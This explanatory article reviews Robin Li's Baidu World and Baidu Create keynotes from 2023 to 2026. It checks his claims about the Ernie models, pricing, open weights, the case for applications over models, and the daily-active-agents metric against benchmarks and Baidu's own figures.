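# Robin Li's keynotes at Baidu World and Baidu Create: Ernie, applications and AGI

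## What are the Baidu World and Baidu Create keynotes?

The Chinese technology company Baidu holds two annual events, Baidu World (百度世界大会) and Baidu Create. Since 2023, Baidu World has taken place in autumn and Baidu Create in spring. Robin Li (李彦宏), Baidu's co-founder, chairman and chief executive, opens both with a keynote. Since October 2023, his keynotes have been mostly about generative AI: the models Baidu trains, the products Baidu and its customers build on them, and his view of where the industry is going.

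Baidu was founded in 2000 and runs the dominant search engine in China, where Google is not available. Wang and Yu (2023) recalled in *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* that it was once the B in "BAT", the acronym for China's internet giants, alongside Alibaba and Tencent. Many observers thought it then fell behind them in video, gaming and social media. Bloomberg reported in *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (Fortune, 2023) that Baidu was counting on AI to overtake them. The company now sells chips, cloud computing, models and finished AI products, and it operates driverless taxis. Baidu therefore has something to sell at every level of the AI industry when Li talks about which part deserves the most money.

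### The two events

Baidu World began in 2006. Baidu (2023) described it as the company's most important annual launch event for strategy, technology and products when announcing that year's edition. The 2023 edition was the first held in person in four years and the first open to the general public. It had a main stage and eight smaller forums for business customers, developers, partners and investors. The intended audience changes with the theme. In 2026, when Li spoke about how companies should organise themselves, one forum was about management. Ziniu News' *如何让AI推进智能组织建设？* (2026) listed Baidu's head of human resources and the economist He Fan among that forum's speakers.

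Create is for software developers. Li said more than 5,000 developers and enthusiasts came in 2024, a figure repeated in Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu's AI Tools Turn Everyone Into a Developer*. TechNode (2025) reported that the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia and the robot maker Unitree attended in 2025, and that Baidu opened an app-building competition with 70 million yuan (about $9.6 million) in prize money. The 2026 edition ran for two days and included more than 30 open classes, a small hackathon and a 10,000-square-metre exhibition, according to Huanqiu's *Create2026百度AI开发者大会* (2026).

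The keynotes differ less than the events do. Li has launched new models at both, and he tends to repeat an argument from one at the other six months later.

### The vocabulary

Ernie (文心) is Baidu's family of foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that developers can use to build many different products. The press often uses the term "large language model", or LLM, instead. *Baidu unveils latest version of LLM, Ernie 4.0* (Fan, 2023), published in China Daily, describes an LLM as an algorithm that learns from huge amounts of data.

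Ernie Bot is Baidu's chatbot, and it runs on an Ernie model. English reports often use "Ernie" for both, which causes confusion. Fortune reported in October 2023 that the chatbot had 45 million users. On the same day, Li compared the model with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers charge by the token. At Create 2025, Baidu priced its Ernie 4.5 Turbo model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 3.2 yuan per million output tokens, according to TechNode. A request with a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output would therefore cost 0.004 yuan, less than a tenth of a US cent.

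An application is a product that uses a model to do something for a person or a company. Li calls an application "AI-native" if its makers designed it around the model from the start. Before Baidu World 2023, Baidu published his three tests for an AI-native application: users should be able to operate it in ordinary language, it should make full use of the model's abilities, and its menus should go no more than two levels deep.

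An agent (智能体) is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An early example is the Xinxiang app, which Baidu launched at Create 2025. The user types in a task, and a group of agents carries it out. The app handled about 200 kinds of task at launch.

Li uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI as smart as a human. His best-known forecast about it comes from an interview in Paris, not a Baidu event.

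### Seven keynotes, 2023 to 2026

| Event | Date | City | Theme | Main announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu World 2023 | 17 October 2023 | Beijing | "Prompt the World" | The Ernie 4.0 model |
| Create 2024 | 16 April 2024 | Shenzhen | "Create the Future" | Three toolkits for building agents, applications and custom models |
| Baidu World 2024 | 12 November 2024 | Shanghai | "Applications Are Here" (应用来了) | iRAG, for more accurate AI images, and Miaoda, for building apps without code |
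| Create 2025 | 25 April 2025 | Wuhan | Li's line: "it's the apps that will rule" | Ernie 4.5 Turbo, Ernie X1 Turbo and the Xinxiang agent app |
| Baidu World 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Beijing | "Emergent Effects" | Ernie 5.0 and new Kunlun chips |
| Create 2026 | 13 May 2026 | Beijing | "Agents at Scale" | The general-purpose agent DuMate, and a new measure of AI use |
| Baidu World 2026 | 12 November 2026 | Beijing | "The Next Act: The Intelligent Organisation" (下一幕，智能组织) | A marketplace for model tokens, and a preview of Ernie 5.5 Flash |

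Baidu (2024) announced the date, venue and theme of Create 2024 two weeks ahead. Li's speech there had a different title from the theme, "Everyone is a Developer", according to Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li*. Sources differ by a day on the date of Baidu World 2024. Baidu (2024) dated its release Shanghai, 13 November, and wrote that the event had taken place "today", whereas Huanqiu's *百度文心大模型技术再升级* (2024) and ACB News' *AI applications are a key force to promote economic development* (2024) both put it on the 12th. The difference is probably due to time zones, because the release went out in the early afternoon of the 12th on the US east coast, when it was already past midnight in Shanghai.

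### What happens on stage

A keynote usually combines a thesis about the industry, demonstrations, product launches and some customers' results, in varying proportions. At Baidu World 2023, for example, Robin Li spoke in a converted steel mill in western Beijing. He argued that foundation models had acquired four abilities (understanding, generation, reasoning and memory) that made a new kind of application possible, then demonstrated each in turn. Li Yuan, a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, gave the fullest account of what the audience saw (Li Yuan (2023)).

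The test of understanding was a muddled question about a home loan. The speaker wants to go back to Chengde, in Hebei province, to buy a home, and asks whether they can borrow from the housing provident fund, a savings scheme that employees and employers pay into. Only at the end do they mention that they work in Beijing. A useful answer depends on an unstated fact, that the speaker pays into the fund in one place but has their official household registration in another. Ernie Bot worked this out and answered correctly.

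The demonstration of generation produced advertising for a car. Given a short prompt and a picture, the system changed the background, took product information from the manufacturer's website and made a video of a computer-generated presenter describing the car. It also produced a poster and five pieces of advertising copy. The whole set took less than three minutes to make.

To demonstrate reasoning, Robin Li posed mathematics questions that Baidu's release called "complex geometry problems" (Baidu, 2023). Li Yuan described one of them, a word problem about converting the volume of a cone into that of a rectangular box. Ernie Bot solved it step by step, naming the knowledge each step required. Baidu presented this as help with children's homework, and the problem as Li Yuan described it is at about that level.

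In the last demonstration, of memory, Li had Ernie Bot draft a martial-arts story, then asked it to add first relationships between the characters and then more dramatic conflict. The later drafts stayed consistent with the first, including in what each character could do. Accounts differ on what the program wrote. *Baidu launches latest large language model* (Fan, 2023) describes a martial-arts novel written in real time, while Engadget's *Baidu's CEO says its ERNIE AI 'is not inferior in any aspect'* (2023) describes the plot of a short story. Li Yuan gives the most specific and most modest account, an outline for a novel.

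Bloomberg's reporter noted that Li asked his questions by voice and in real time, whereas in March 2023 he had introduced Ernie Bot with a scripted video. A live demonstration is somewhat stronger evidence because the system can fail in front of the audience. But Baidu chose the four tasks, so success on them doesn't show how often the system fails on others. Later events were not entirely live either. At Baidu World 2026, the company showed a clip, generated by its own video software, in which a digital human interviews Li, according to Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026).

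Most of the products launched in 2023 were existing Baidu services with an AI model added. The new search engine answered a question about how countries' industrial output had compared over twenty years with an animated bar chart instead of links. When a user asked where to go hiking near Beijing, it suggested several mountains, then replaced them with gentler ones after the user ticked "beginner" and "with children". Later keynotes gave more attention to customers' results. The main example at Baidu World 2024 was the carmaker BYD. According to Baidu, BYD turned 119% more sales leads into business after it deployed an Ernie agent.

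### From models to organisations

The subject of Li's keynotes has changed over the three years, and the event themes have followed it fairly closely. In 2023 the main subject was the model. By the November 2024 keynote it was applications, and at a round table that afternoon Li said that a model produces no direct value until somebody builds a useful product on it (Yfchuhai, 2024). He kept to this in 2025, telling developers in Wuhan that there would be many models but that applications would rule. Fan's *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips* (2025) reported that in Beijing that November he complained that chips were taking most of the industry's money. In May 2026 the subject was agents, and in November it was the companies that use them. These subjects overlapped more than the themes suggest. AI-native applications already filled much of the 2023 event, and in 2024 Li was already predicting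 that agents would become the main form of application. According to Caixin's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026), Li now stresses how AI will remake companies because Baidu is pushing its agents and looking for more users. The 2026 theme also echoes a remark from 2016, when Li told the same conference that the internet's next act was artificial intelligence, as 零态LT's *AI时代组织如何进化？* (2026) noted.

### The record and its translations

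Baidu published a video and a full transcript of the 2023 keynote. It also issues English press releases for the events, which news sites often reprint word for word. Each release covers the whole conference, so a figure in it may have come from a speaker other than Li. At Baidu World 2024, for instance, chief technology officer Haifeng Wang announced that Ernie Bot had 430 million users.

Press reports vary in how independent they are of Baidu. Huanqiu's long article on Create 2026 repeats Baidu's performance claims without comment and ends by predicting that the conference will be a milestone for the industry. Bloomberg's October 2023 report includes two facts missing from Baidu's release: ChatGPT had an estimated 180 million users, about four times as many as Ernie Bot, and Baidu's shares fell about 1.5% that day. China Daily usually quotes outside analysts. The two in its October 2023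 article on Ernie 4.0 discussed the market, and neither reported having tried the model.

English translations of Li's remarks can differ in strength, so anyone quoting him in English should check the Chinese. His most famous line from 2023, as Li Yuan recorded it, was that Ernie 4.0 was "毫不逊色" (roughly "not the least bit inferior") compared with GPT-4. Bloomberg has "not inferior in any respect" and Engadget "not inferior in any aspect", while China Daily paraphrased it as "on par". The Bloomberg and Engadget versions sound like claims about every individual ability, which the idiom doesn't necessarily imply.

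A remark from Create 2025 has a similar problem. TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* quotes Li as calling models and chips "essentially meaningless" without applications, but its opening sentence has them lacking "real value". The second version is closer to the Chinese and makes a narrower, economic point. (The same article places the speech on a Sunday. It was a Friday.)

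In Huanqiu's Chinese text, Li said at Create 2026 that the application, not the model, had the leading role in AI for the first time. TechNode (2026) translates this as "what really made AI go viral was not the model, but the application". That version seems to merge the line with the remark just before it, about agents breaking through to a wider public, and it changes a judgement about what matters in AI into one about what made it popular.

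## What did Li claim for the Ernie models, and did the claims hold?

Li introduced Ernie Bot with his scripted video on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu's shares in Hong Kong fell by as much as 10% that day.

### Ernie 4.0 and GPT-4

Seven months later, at Baidu World 2023, Li said that Ernie 4.0 had improved greatly in the four abilities he demonstrated, and that it now matched GPT-4. The strength of the GPT-4 comparison depends on the translation. Engadget's version, "not inferior in any aspect", would be false if GPT-4 did better on a single task. *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie now matches OpenAI's GPT-4* (Pan, 2023) quotes him as saying that the model's "generalised abilities" were by no means inferior. That is a claim about the average, so it could be true even if Ernie did worse on many individual tasks. It is also closer to the Chinese, in which Li referred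 to the model's 综合水平, or overall level.

The stronger version of Li's claim was false on the day he made it. Pan reported that Ernie Bot shut down the conversation and suggested other topics when users raised subjects that are politically sensitive in China. GPT-4 had no such restriction.

The weaker version of the claim is harder to judge. Li's evidence was the stage demonstrations. Pan described the mathematics in them as "basic arithmetic", and neither Pan nor Engadget reports a benchmark score from Li. Most people in the audience couldn't easily compare the models themselves because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, although Microsoft was promoting its GPT-4-powered Bing Chat there. Lu Yanxia, an analyst at the consultancy IDC, told Reuters that the launch had no major highlights compared with the previous version.

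### Prices against DeepSeek

By Create 2025, the rival Li talked about was DeepSeek, a Chinese company in Hangzhou whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention after its release that January. Li told the developers in Wuhan that DeepSeek's models handled only text and were slow and expensive by Chinese standards. He then launched two cheaper models. He priced Ernie 4.5 Turbo, a general model, at 40% of the price of DeepSeek's V3. He priced Ernie X1 Turbo, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers), at 25% of the price of R1.

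| Model | One million tokens in | One million tokens out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | 0.8 yuan | 3.2 yuan | 4 yuan |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 yuan | 8 yuan | 10 yuan |
| Ernie X1 Turbo | 1 yuan | 4 yuan | 5 yuan |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 yuan | 16 yuan | 20 yuan |

Both percentages were right at list prices. But DeepSeek had been offering night-time discounts since February, 50% on V3 and 75% on R1, so R1 cost exactly as much as X1 Turbo between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. A lower price per token also doesn't always make a task cheaper. Users pay for the tokens a model generates while reasoning, so a 75% discount saves nothing if the model needs four times as many tokens to reach an answer.

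A low price also isn't much evidence of quality. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines each model's results on a fixed set of tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. Ernie 4.5 300B A47B, a version of Ernie 4.5 that anyone can download, stood at 15 on the index in March 2026, according to Dataconomy's *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the leading model that January, had scored 51. The comparison is harsh, since the Ernie model was about a year old by then.

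### Li's change of mind on open models

Li spent much of 2024 arguing against open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are released so that anyone can download, run and alter them. At Create that April, he said open models would fall further and further behind. He argued that Baidu could trim Ernie 4.0 into smaller models that would either outperform open models of the same size or match them for less money. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called open models a 智商税, literally an "IQ tax", slang for money people waste because they don't know better. ChinaTechNews, in *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026), says he called open-source AI a "wealth trap", which may be a garbled translation of the same phrase.

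Li changed his position seven months later, after DeepSeek released R1 with its weights on 20 January 2025. On 14 February Baidu announced that it would open the Ernie 4.5 series from 30 June. Four days later, Li said on an earnings call that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening your best models greatly helps adoption, because people try them out of curiosity. Baidu released ten models on 30 June as planned, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

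Li's new reason doesn't contradict his old argument. In 2024 he was talking about which kind of model gives customers more for their money, and in 2025 about how to get customers to look at a model. An open model could be worse value and still spread faster. But his forecast that open models would fall further and further behind had plainly failed by the time he was cutting prices to compete with one.

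Baidu's practice since then has been mixed. It kept Ernie 5.0 closed, and Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* lists the model as proprietary, with no weights available. In November 2026 Baidu opened the much smaller Ernie 5.5 Flash. The Base model, which has had only the first and longest stage of training, came out on 5 November. The Preview, which was trained further for coding, office work and agents, followed on 24 November. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) points out that only the Preview has the Apache licence, while the Base has its own terms. ChinaTechNews again attributes the decision to open the model largely to competition from DeepSeek and other open models.

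### Ernie 5.0: liked by voters, weaker on tests

Li launched Ernie 5.0 at Baidu World in November 2025. Baidu's main technical claim was that it had trained one model from scratch on text, images, video and audio together, and that the model could both understand and produce all four. Its engineers believed it was the first model of its size to do this, at least among those whose makers had disclosed their designs.

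The most favorable evidence came from LMArena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating, similar to a chess rating. Shortly before the launch, Aigazine reported that a preview of Ernie 5.0 had tied for second place in the world with 1,432 points. The score was based on 2,132 votes and had a margin of error of 13 points either way. LMArena ranked each model by counting the models that were better beyond the margin of error and adding one. A new model with few votes has a wide margin, so fewer rivals count as better, which tends to improve its rank.

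In December, Pandaily's *Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* (2025) ranked a later preview first worldwide, with 1,451 points. This is almost certainly a mistake, and the report should probably have said first among Chinese models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had entered the same table in November with 1,501 points, and Pandaily's list of beaten rivals includes models from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Google. In January 2026, a newer version of Ernie 5.0 scored higher than the preview, with 1,460 points, but ranked eighth.

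The model did much worse on fixed tests. It scored 29.1 on the Artificial Analysis index in March 2026, according to Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, compared with 51 for the January leader. Design for Online's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* ranks it 105th of 365 models. The individual scores explain some of the gap between the index and LMArena's voters. Ernie 5.0 got 85% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 25% on TerminalBench Hard, where a model has to complete computer tasks by typing commands. LMArena's voters mostly judge chat replies, so an inability to finish long tasks would hardly affect their votes, but it would affect agents, which Li was by then presenting as the main use of AI.

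Even Baidu's own tests, published in February 2026 in the ERNIE Team's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), gave mixed results. Ernie 5.0 beat GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting on 12 of 21 language tests. It was strongest on factual recall. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 74.0 to GPT-5's 51.3, and also beat Gemini 3 Pro. On problems from HMMT, an American student mathematics competition, it scored 79.6 to GPT-5's 93.3.

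The team's written summary of Ernie 5.0's results is more favorable than the scores in its table. The team wrote that on general reasoning, mathematics and coding, Ernie 5.0 matches or outperforms DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on most tests. Of the ten such tests in the table, Ernie 5.0 beats GPT-5 on three, DeepSeek on four and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five. A few of the other results count as matches, since Ernie 5.0 trails Gemini by less than a twentieth of a point on two tests, but a gap of nearly 14 points on HMMT does not.

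The model had looked better earlier in training. When the team compared its base version with those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, it won on 19 of 22 tests. The two comparisons don't use the same rivals, but this result at least suggests that Baidu's weakness was in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason at length and to act.

### How a model can use a twentieth of itself

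Ernie 5.0 and Ernie 5.5 Flash are mixture-of-experts models, in which most of the parameters (learned numbers) belong to many small, separate networks called experts. Ernie 5.0 uses less than 3% of its parameters on any one token, and Ernie 5.5 Flash uses 5% (14 billion of 280 billion). An ordinary "dense" model uses nearly all of its parameters on every token.

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the smaller one, which has 43 layers. Each layer after the first contains 512 experts, plus one more that every token goes through. For each token, a router scores all 512, and the layer runs the ten with the highest scores, combines their results and passes them to the next layer, which chooses again from its own 512. Ten out of 512 is about 2%, but the overall figure is 5% because some parts of the model, such as the attention mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, work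 on every token.

A model does roughly two calculations per token for each parameter it uses, so Ernie 5.5 Flash needs about 28 billion per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 560 billion. It therefore does about a twentieth of the computation per token, in both training and use. The design doesn't reduce memory use in the same way, because any expert may be needed at any moment and all 280 billion parameters have to be loaded. At one byte each, they fill about 280 gigabytes. The design therefore suits a cloud company that serves many users from the same machines much better than someone with a single graphics card.

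It also depends on good choices by the router. Baidu's engineers found that a single router's scores were only weakly related to how useful each expert was. An expert that the router passes over isn't trained on that token, so the router tends to repeat a bad choice. In Ernie 5.5 Flash, several routers score the experts jointly, and according to Baidu their scores match usefulness noticeably better. The engineers also reduced the computation needed for long documents. Only one layer in seven has access to every earlier token individually. The others compress each block of 128 tokens into a single entry and keep only the most recent tokens in full, which helps make a limit of a million tokens practical.

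### What Baidu's 6% for Ernie 5.1 leaves out

Baidu released Ernie 5.1 on 9 May 2026, four days before that year's Create. Huanqiu reported that the model had reached a leading level at about 6% of the usual pre-training cost for models of its size. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Baidu attributed the saving to "multi-dimensional elastic pre-training".

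The Ernie 5.0 report describes a technique of this kind, in which Baidu trained smaller versions of the model inside the full one. During training, it left out some layers a quarter of the time, made only some of the experts available a fifth of the time, and used fewer experts per token a fifth of the time. This trained the model to work with parts missing, so Baidu could later extract a smaller model instead of training one from scratch. A version with 35.8% of the total parameters, and 53.7% of those active on each token, performed nearly as well as the full model.

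If Ernie 5.1 came out of Ernie 5.0 in this way, the 6% is the additional cost after paying for the larger model. That would save Baidu money, but a company without an Ernie 5.0 to start from couldn't repeat it. Huanqiu gives no amount in yuan and does not name the models in the comparison, so the figure can't be checked from its report. The one ranking it cites is first place among Chinese models on LMArena's search board, which ranks models on answers that draw on the web, something a search company should do well at.

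### Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview

Baidu opened access to the Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview on 11 November 2026, the day before Baidu World, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Sun Tianxiang, head of foundation model development, rather than Li, explained the model at the event. It differs from Ernie 5.0 in size and also in handling only text. It makes pictures and video indirectly, by writing code and operating other programs. Baidu had criticised DeepSeek in 2025 for text-only models like this. *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview*, from 钛媒体 (the Chinese edition of TMTPost), describes Ernie 5.5 Flash's main specifications as about the same as those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

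Baidu's claims for ERNIE 5.5 Flash were narrower than the one Li had made against GPT-4. The company said the Base model had the best results among models of the same size, comparing it with three Chinese models of 284 to 310 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). For the Preview, it published a table of 20 tests, and Local Model Watch's *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026) reprints 13 of them with scores for four Chinese rivals. Ernie leads on four of the 13, which are three tests of office tasks and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. On APEX-Agents, which also tests office work, it scored 64.2, while Tencent's Hy4 scored 75 or more. These are Baidu's own measurements, but the company is probably not hiding much, since it published many results in which Ernie trails its rivals.

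The best outside evidence is from Code Arena, where people vote on websites that models have built. 钛媒体 reported that Ernie had 1,668 points there in mid-November, ranking it second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones. The magazine's reporter also tried the model and was enthusiastic throughout. Ernie built an interactive personality quiz from one short request in 137 seconds, and a business board game in just under 20 minutes. The reporter conceded that simple games made from a single request turn out much the same whichever model makes them, and that complicated movement in Ernie's videos still needed work.

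Ernie is no longer especially cheap. Excluding a temporary half-price offer, the Preview costs 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens at busy times, and half as much at quiet times. The busy-time prices match those of DeepSeek V3 in April 2025, when Li was undercutting it by 60%.

### The promise of August 2026

Three months before these releases, Baidu's management told investors that Ernie would return to the top tier of the AI industry. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026), which took the remark from a report on the second-quarter earnings call, attributes it to management, not to Li by name, and notes that this was a target, not an achievement. In October 2023 Li had said that Ernie was level with the best model there was, but by speaking of a "return" the company now accepted that Ernie had dropped out of the leading group. Scores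 on the Artificial Analysis index supported this. In the same week Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, a point behind the best models of DeepSeek and Zhipu. Ernie 5.0 had scored 29.1 in March, although its reported size is roughly a hundred times that of Alibaba's model.

Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index on 27 October 2026, and its scores are not comparable with the older ones. The leaders were American, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 50. The best Chinese model in the announcement was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 both scored 32. Ernie does not appear in the announcement, and Ernie 5.5 was not out yet.

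Baidu's own table allows a rough estimate of how the new model would compare. Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview beats the same version of DeepSeek on nine of the 13 tests and the same version of GLM on twelve. That would place it a little above 32, among the better open Chinese models but well below Kimi and even further below the American models. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also suggests a gap. Ernie's 46.5% is the best score in Baidu's comparison, but Kimi scored 67% when Artificial Analysis ran the test. A larger Ernie 5.5 might close some of the gap, but the model Baidu had released by the end of November did not return the company to the top tier.

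## Why does Li say applications matter more than models?

Li's argument that the value of AI lies in its applications suits Baidu because, if he is right, it matters less that Ernie has fallen behind. But he was already making this argument in 2023, when he rated Ernie equal to GPT-4, and one part of it is older than Ernie Bot. He developed it over almost four years of speeches.

### The argument and where it comes from

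Li's central premise, which he stated at the round table in 2024, is that a model is worth something only when somebody uses it. He repeated it on 17 November 2026 in Shenzhen at the APEC CEO Summit, a meeting of business leaders from around the Pacific. His example was driverless taxis. More than a million people die on the roads each year, he said, and driverless cars are about ten times safer than human drivers, according to The Paper's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期* (2026). The premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether the companies that build models or those that build applications will make more money.

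In November 2023, Li also argued that companies were wasting resources by continuing to develop new foundation models (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’*). He was speaking at an industry event in Shenzhen, not at a Baidu keynote. He compared models to operating systems, saying that developers needed only a few of them and should be writing millions of AI-native applications. He cited the smartphone as a precedent because it made room for applications such as Uber and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

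There was plenty of duplication at the time, and a Tencent executive spoke of a "war of a hundred models". But nobody could know which models would turn out to be redundant. DeepSeek's R1, which pushed Baidu to change its plans, was still fourteen months away. Li had also launched Ernie 4.0 only a month before the speech, so Baidu stood to gain if other companies stopped building their own models and rented one instead.

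The point about waste is more convincing within a single company. At Baidu World 2026, Li told Yang Yuanqing, the head of Lenovo, that Baidu had at first let each business unit train its own models. This spread its resources thinly, and Baidu later gave the job to a dedicated team, according to 第一财经's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026).

The oldest part of Li's argument is about feedback and comes from his Baidu Create 2022 speech, which Wang and Yu translated in February 2023, before Ernie Bot came out. Li asked how long a blind person would need to solve a scrambled Rubik's cube at one turn per second. He answered that it would take 137 billion years without help, but two and a half minutes if someone said after each turn whether the cube was closer to being solved.

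The first figure is about ten times too small, at least in translation. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, and trying one per second would take roughly 1.4 trillion years. The second figure is plausible. Any cube can be solved in 20 turns or fewer, so 150 seconds allows seven or eight attempts at each turn at the same rate.

Li concluded that innovation needs constant feedback from users and customers. He said Baidu's Kunlun chips had improved through ten years of work on its search engine. The example is flawed because the helper can see the cube and knows how far it is from being solved. Users of an application mostly show a company what they clicked on and whether they came back, which is much less informative.

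At Create 2025, Li warned that better models make new applications possible but can also make an existing application redundant by doing its job themselves. TechNode quoted him advising developers to "find the right scenario, pick the right model ..." (extra training that adapts a model to a task). The advice is sensible, but the warning weakens his general case for applications over models. If a better model can absorb an application, some of the application's value passes to whoever owns the model. The feedback argument also favours companies that own both, since a developer who rents a model can't easily use what they learn from customers to improve it. Together, the premises support Baidu's own strategy of building everything better than they support telling others to leave models alone. Li still urged developers at Create 2026 to turn from foundation models to practical applications,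 according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026).

### The inverted pyramid

At Baidu World in November 2025, Li described the AI industry as an unhealthy pyramid, with chips at the bottom taking most of the money. He argued that in a healthy industry, models would produce ten times the value of the chips, and applications a hundred times.

If chips earn 100, models 10 and applications 1, chips take 90% of the total and applications less than 1%. Li wants the ratio reversed, so that applications take the 90%. The powers of ten look like an illustration rather than actual revenue figures.

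It also isn't clear what "value" means here. If it means revenue, there is a good argument for the picture. Customers pay for applications, the makers of applications pay for models, and the makers of models pay for chips. Chips can therefore earn more than applications only while somebody else, usually an investor, covers the difference. This can continue for some time, though not forever, because companies buy chips years before they finish using them and report some of their AI income under older businesses such as advertising. But the argument shows only that applications must eventually earn more than chips, not that they must earn a hundred times more.

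If "value" means benefit to users, applications could already produce more of it than the models and chips they run on. A safer taxi might save a life for the price of a ride, and that benefit would never appear in the operator's accounts. Li uses this sense of value in his road-safety example but means money when he complains about chips.

Baidu's own revenue figures allow a small test of Li's claim that applications matter more than models. 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) gives the company's AI revenue by type for the third quarter of 2026, along with growth rates that can be used to calculate the figures for a year earlier.

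| Baidu's AI revenue, billion yuan | Q3 2025 (calculated) | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | about flat |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.4 | −15% |
| Total | 9.6 | 13.2 | +37% |

Marketing here means AI-based advertising products, so it is fair to count it as an application. On that basis, applications brought in 56% of Baidu's AI revenue just before Li's speech and 38% a year later. Infrastructure, mostly computing power that Baidu rents to other companies, rose from 44% to 62%. Baidu had started with the inverted pyramid Li wanted, with applications slightly larger than infrastructure, but a year later infrastructure was larger. Li welcomed its growth, and in the results statement that *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) quoted, he called AI infrastructure the main driver of expansion in Baidu's general business.

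### Counting agents instead of tokens

At Create 2026, Li proposed a measure to go with his argument, called daily active agents (DAA). It counts the agents working and delivering results on a given day, and is named after daily active users, the usual measure of a mobile app's success. Cheng (2026), in *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI’s next value metric*, summarised Li's case against counting tokens: they measure cost and input, but value and output are what matter. Li is right, because if two models do the same job and one uses four times as many tokens, a token count makes the wasteful model look better.

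But DAA doesn't measure value either. Cheng, whose article is very favourable to Baidu, describes two useful agents. Famou made the system that runs an automated terminal at Qingdao's port 10.21% more efficient, and an eight-year-old used Miaoda, Baidu's coding agent, to make a program for sharing umbrellas at school. Cheng presents the port as the kind of value that DAA is meant to capture, but the two examples would count equally in a tally of agents.

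Li also predicted that the world's DAA could eventually pass 10 billion, which would be more agents than people, according to Tirto (2026). The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported a lower forecast that IDC published in July: 28.6 million active agents in 2025, 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.216 billion by 2030. In that forecast, the number grows about 2.3 times a year after 2026, and at the same pace it would pass 10 billion in about 2032. IDC's forecast is therefore compatible with Li's prediction, but his is hard to disprove because "eventually" sets no deadline.

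In November, Li said the number of agents active daily inside Baidu had risen from 5,000 to 37,000 over the previous year, according to Xinhua. The number of tasks they completed each week had risen from 84,000 to more than a million.

Averaged over seven days, 84,000 tasks among 5,000 agents is 2.4 tasks per agent per day, and a million tasks among 37,000 agents is about 3.9. The number of agents grew by a factor of 7.4, while the number of tasks per agent grew by a factor of only about 1.6. Most of the growth therefore came from adding agents, which is fine if they are cheap. The figures don't show whether the tasks became harder or more useful.

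They also depend on what Baidu counts. Longport's *From Token to DAA* (2026) says DAA covers agents that are "genuinely active", complete tasks and generate value every day, but gives no threshold for any of these. A daily user is roughly one person, but a company can divide the same work among as many agents as it likes. If an engineer replaces one agent that writes a market report with a planner, three researchers and a writer, DAA rises from one to five, but the customer still gets one report. If the company also counts each researcher's contribution as a completed task, the task figure rises too. The split may well improve the report, but DAA would rise even if the report got worse.

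Baidu still counts tokens. In the same keynote, Li launched a marketplace where companies can buy tokens for different models. Baidu's figures for the marketplace's first month included daily traffic of more than 700 billion tokens.

### New motors in old factories

Li began his November 2026 argument by saying that many company heads were asking why they spend more and more on tokens when revenue and profit don't rise. Many customers evidently still saw AI as a cost. A year earlier, Li had told the same conference that once a company makes AI a native capability, intelligence "is no longer a cost" and becomes productivity, according to Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* (2025).

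Li's explanation was that companies had adopted AI without reorganising around it, which he compared to changing a factory's motor without redesigning the factory. He calls a company designed around AI, instead of the usual hierarchy of departments, an "intelligent organisation".

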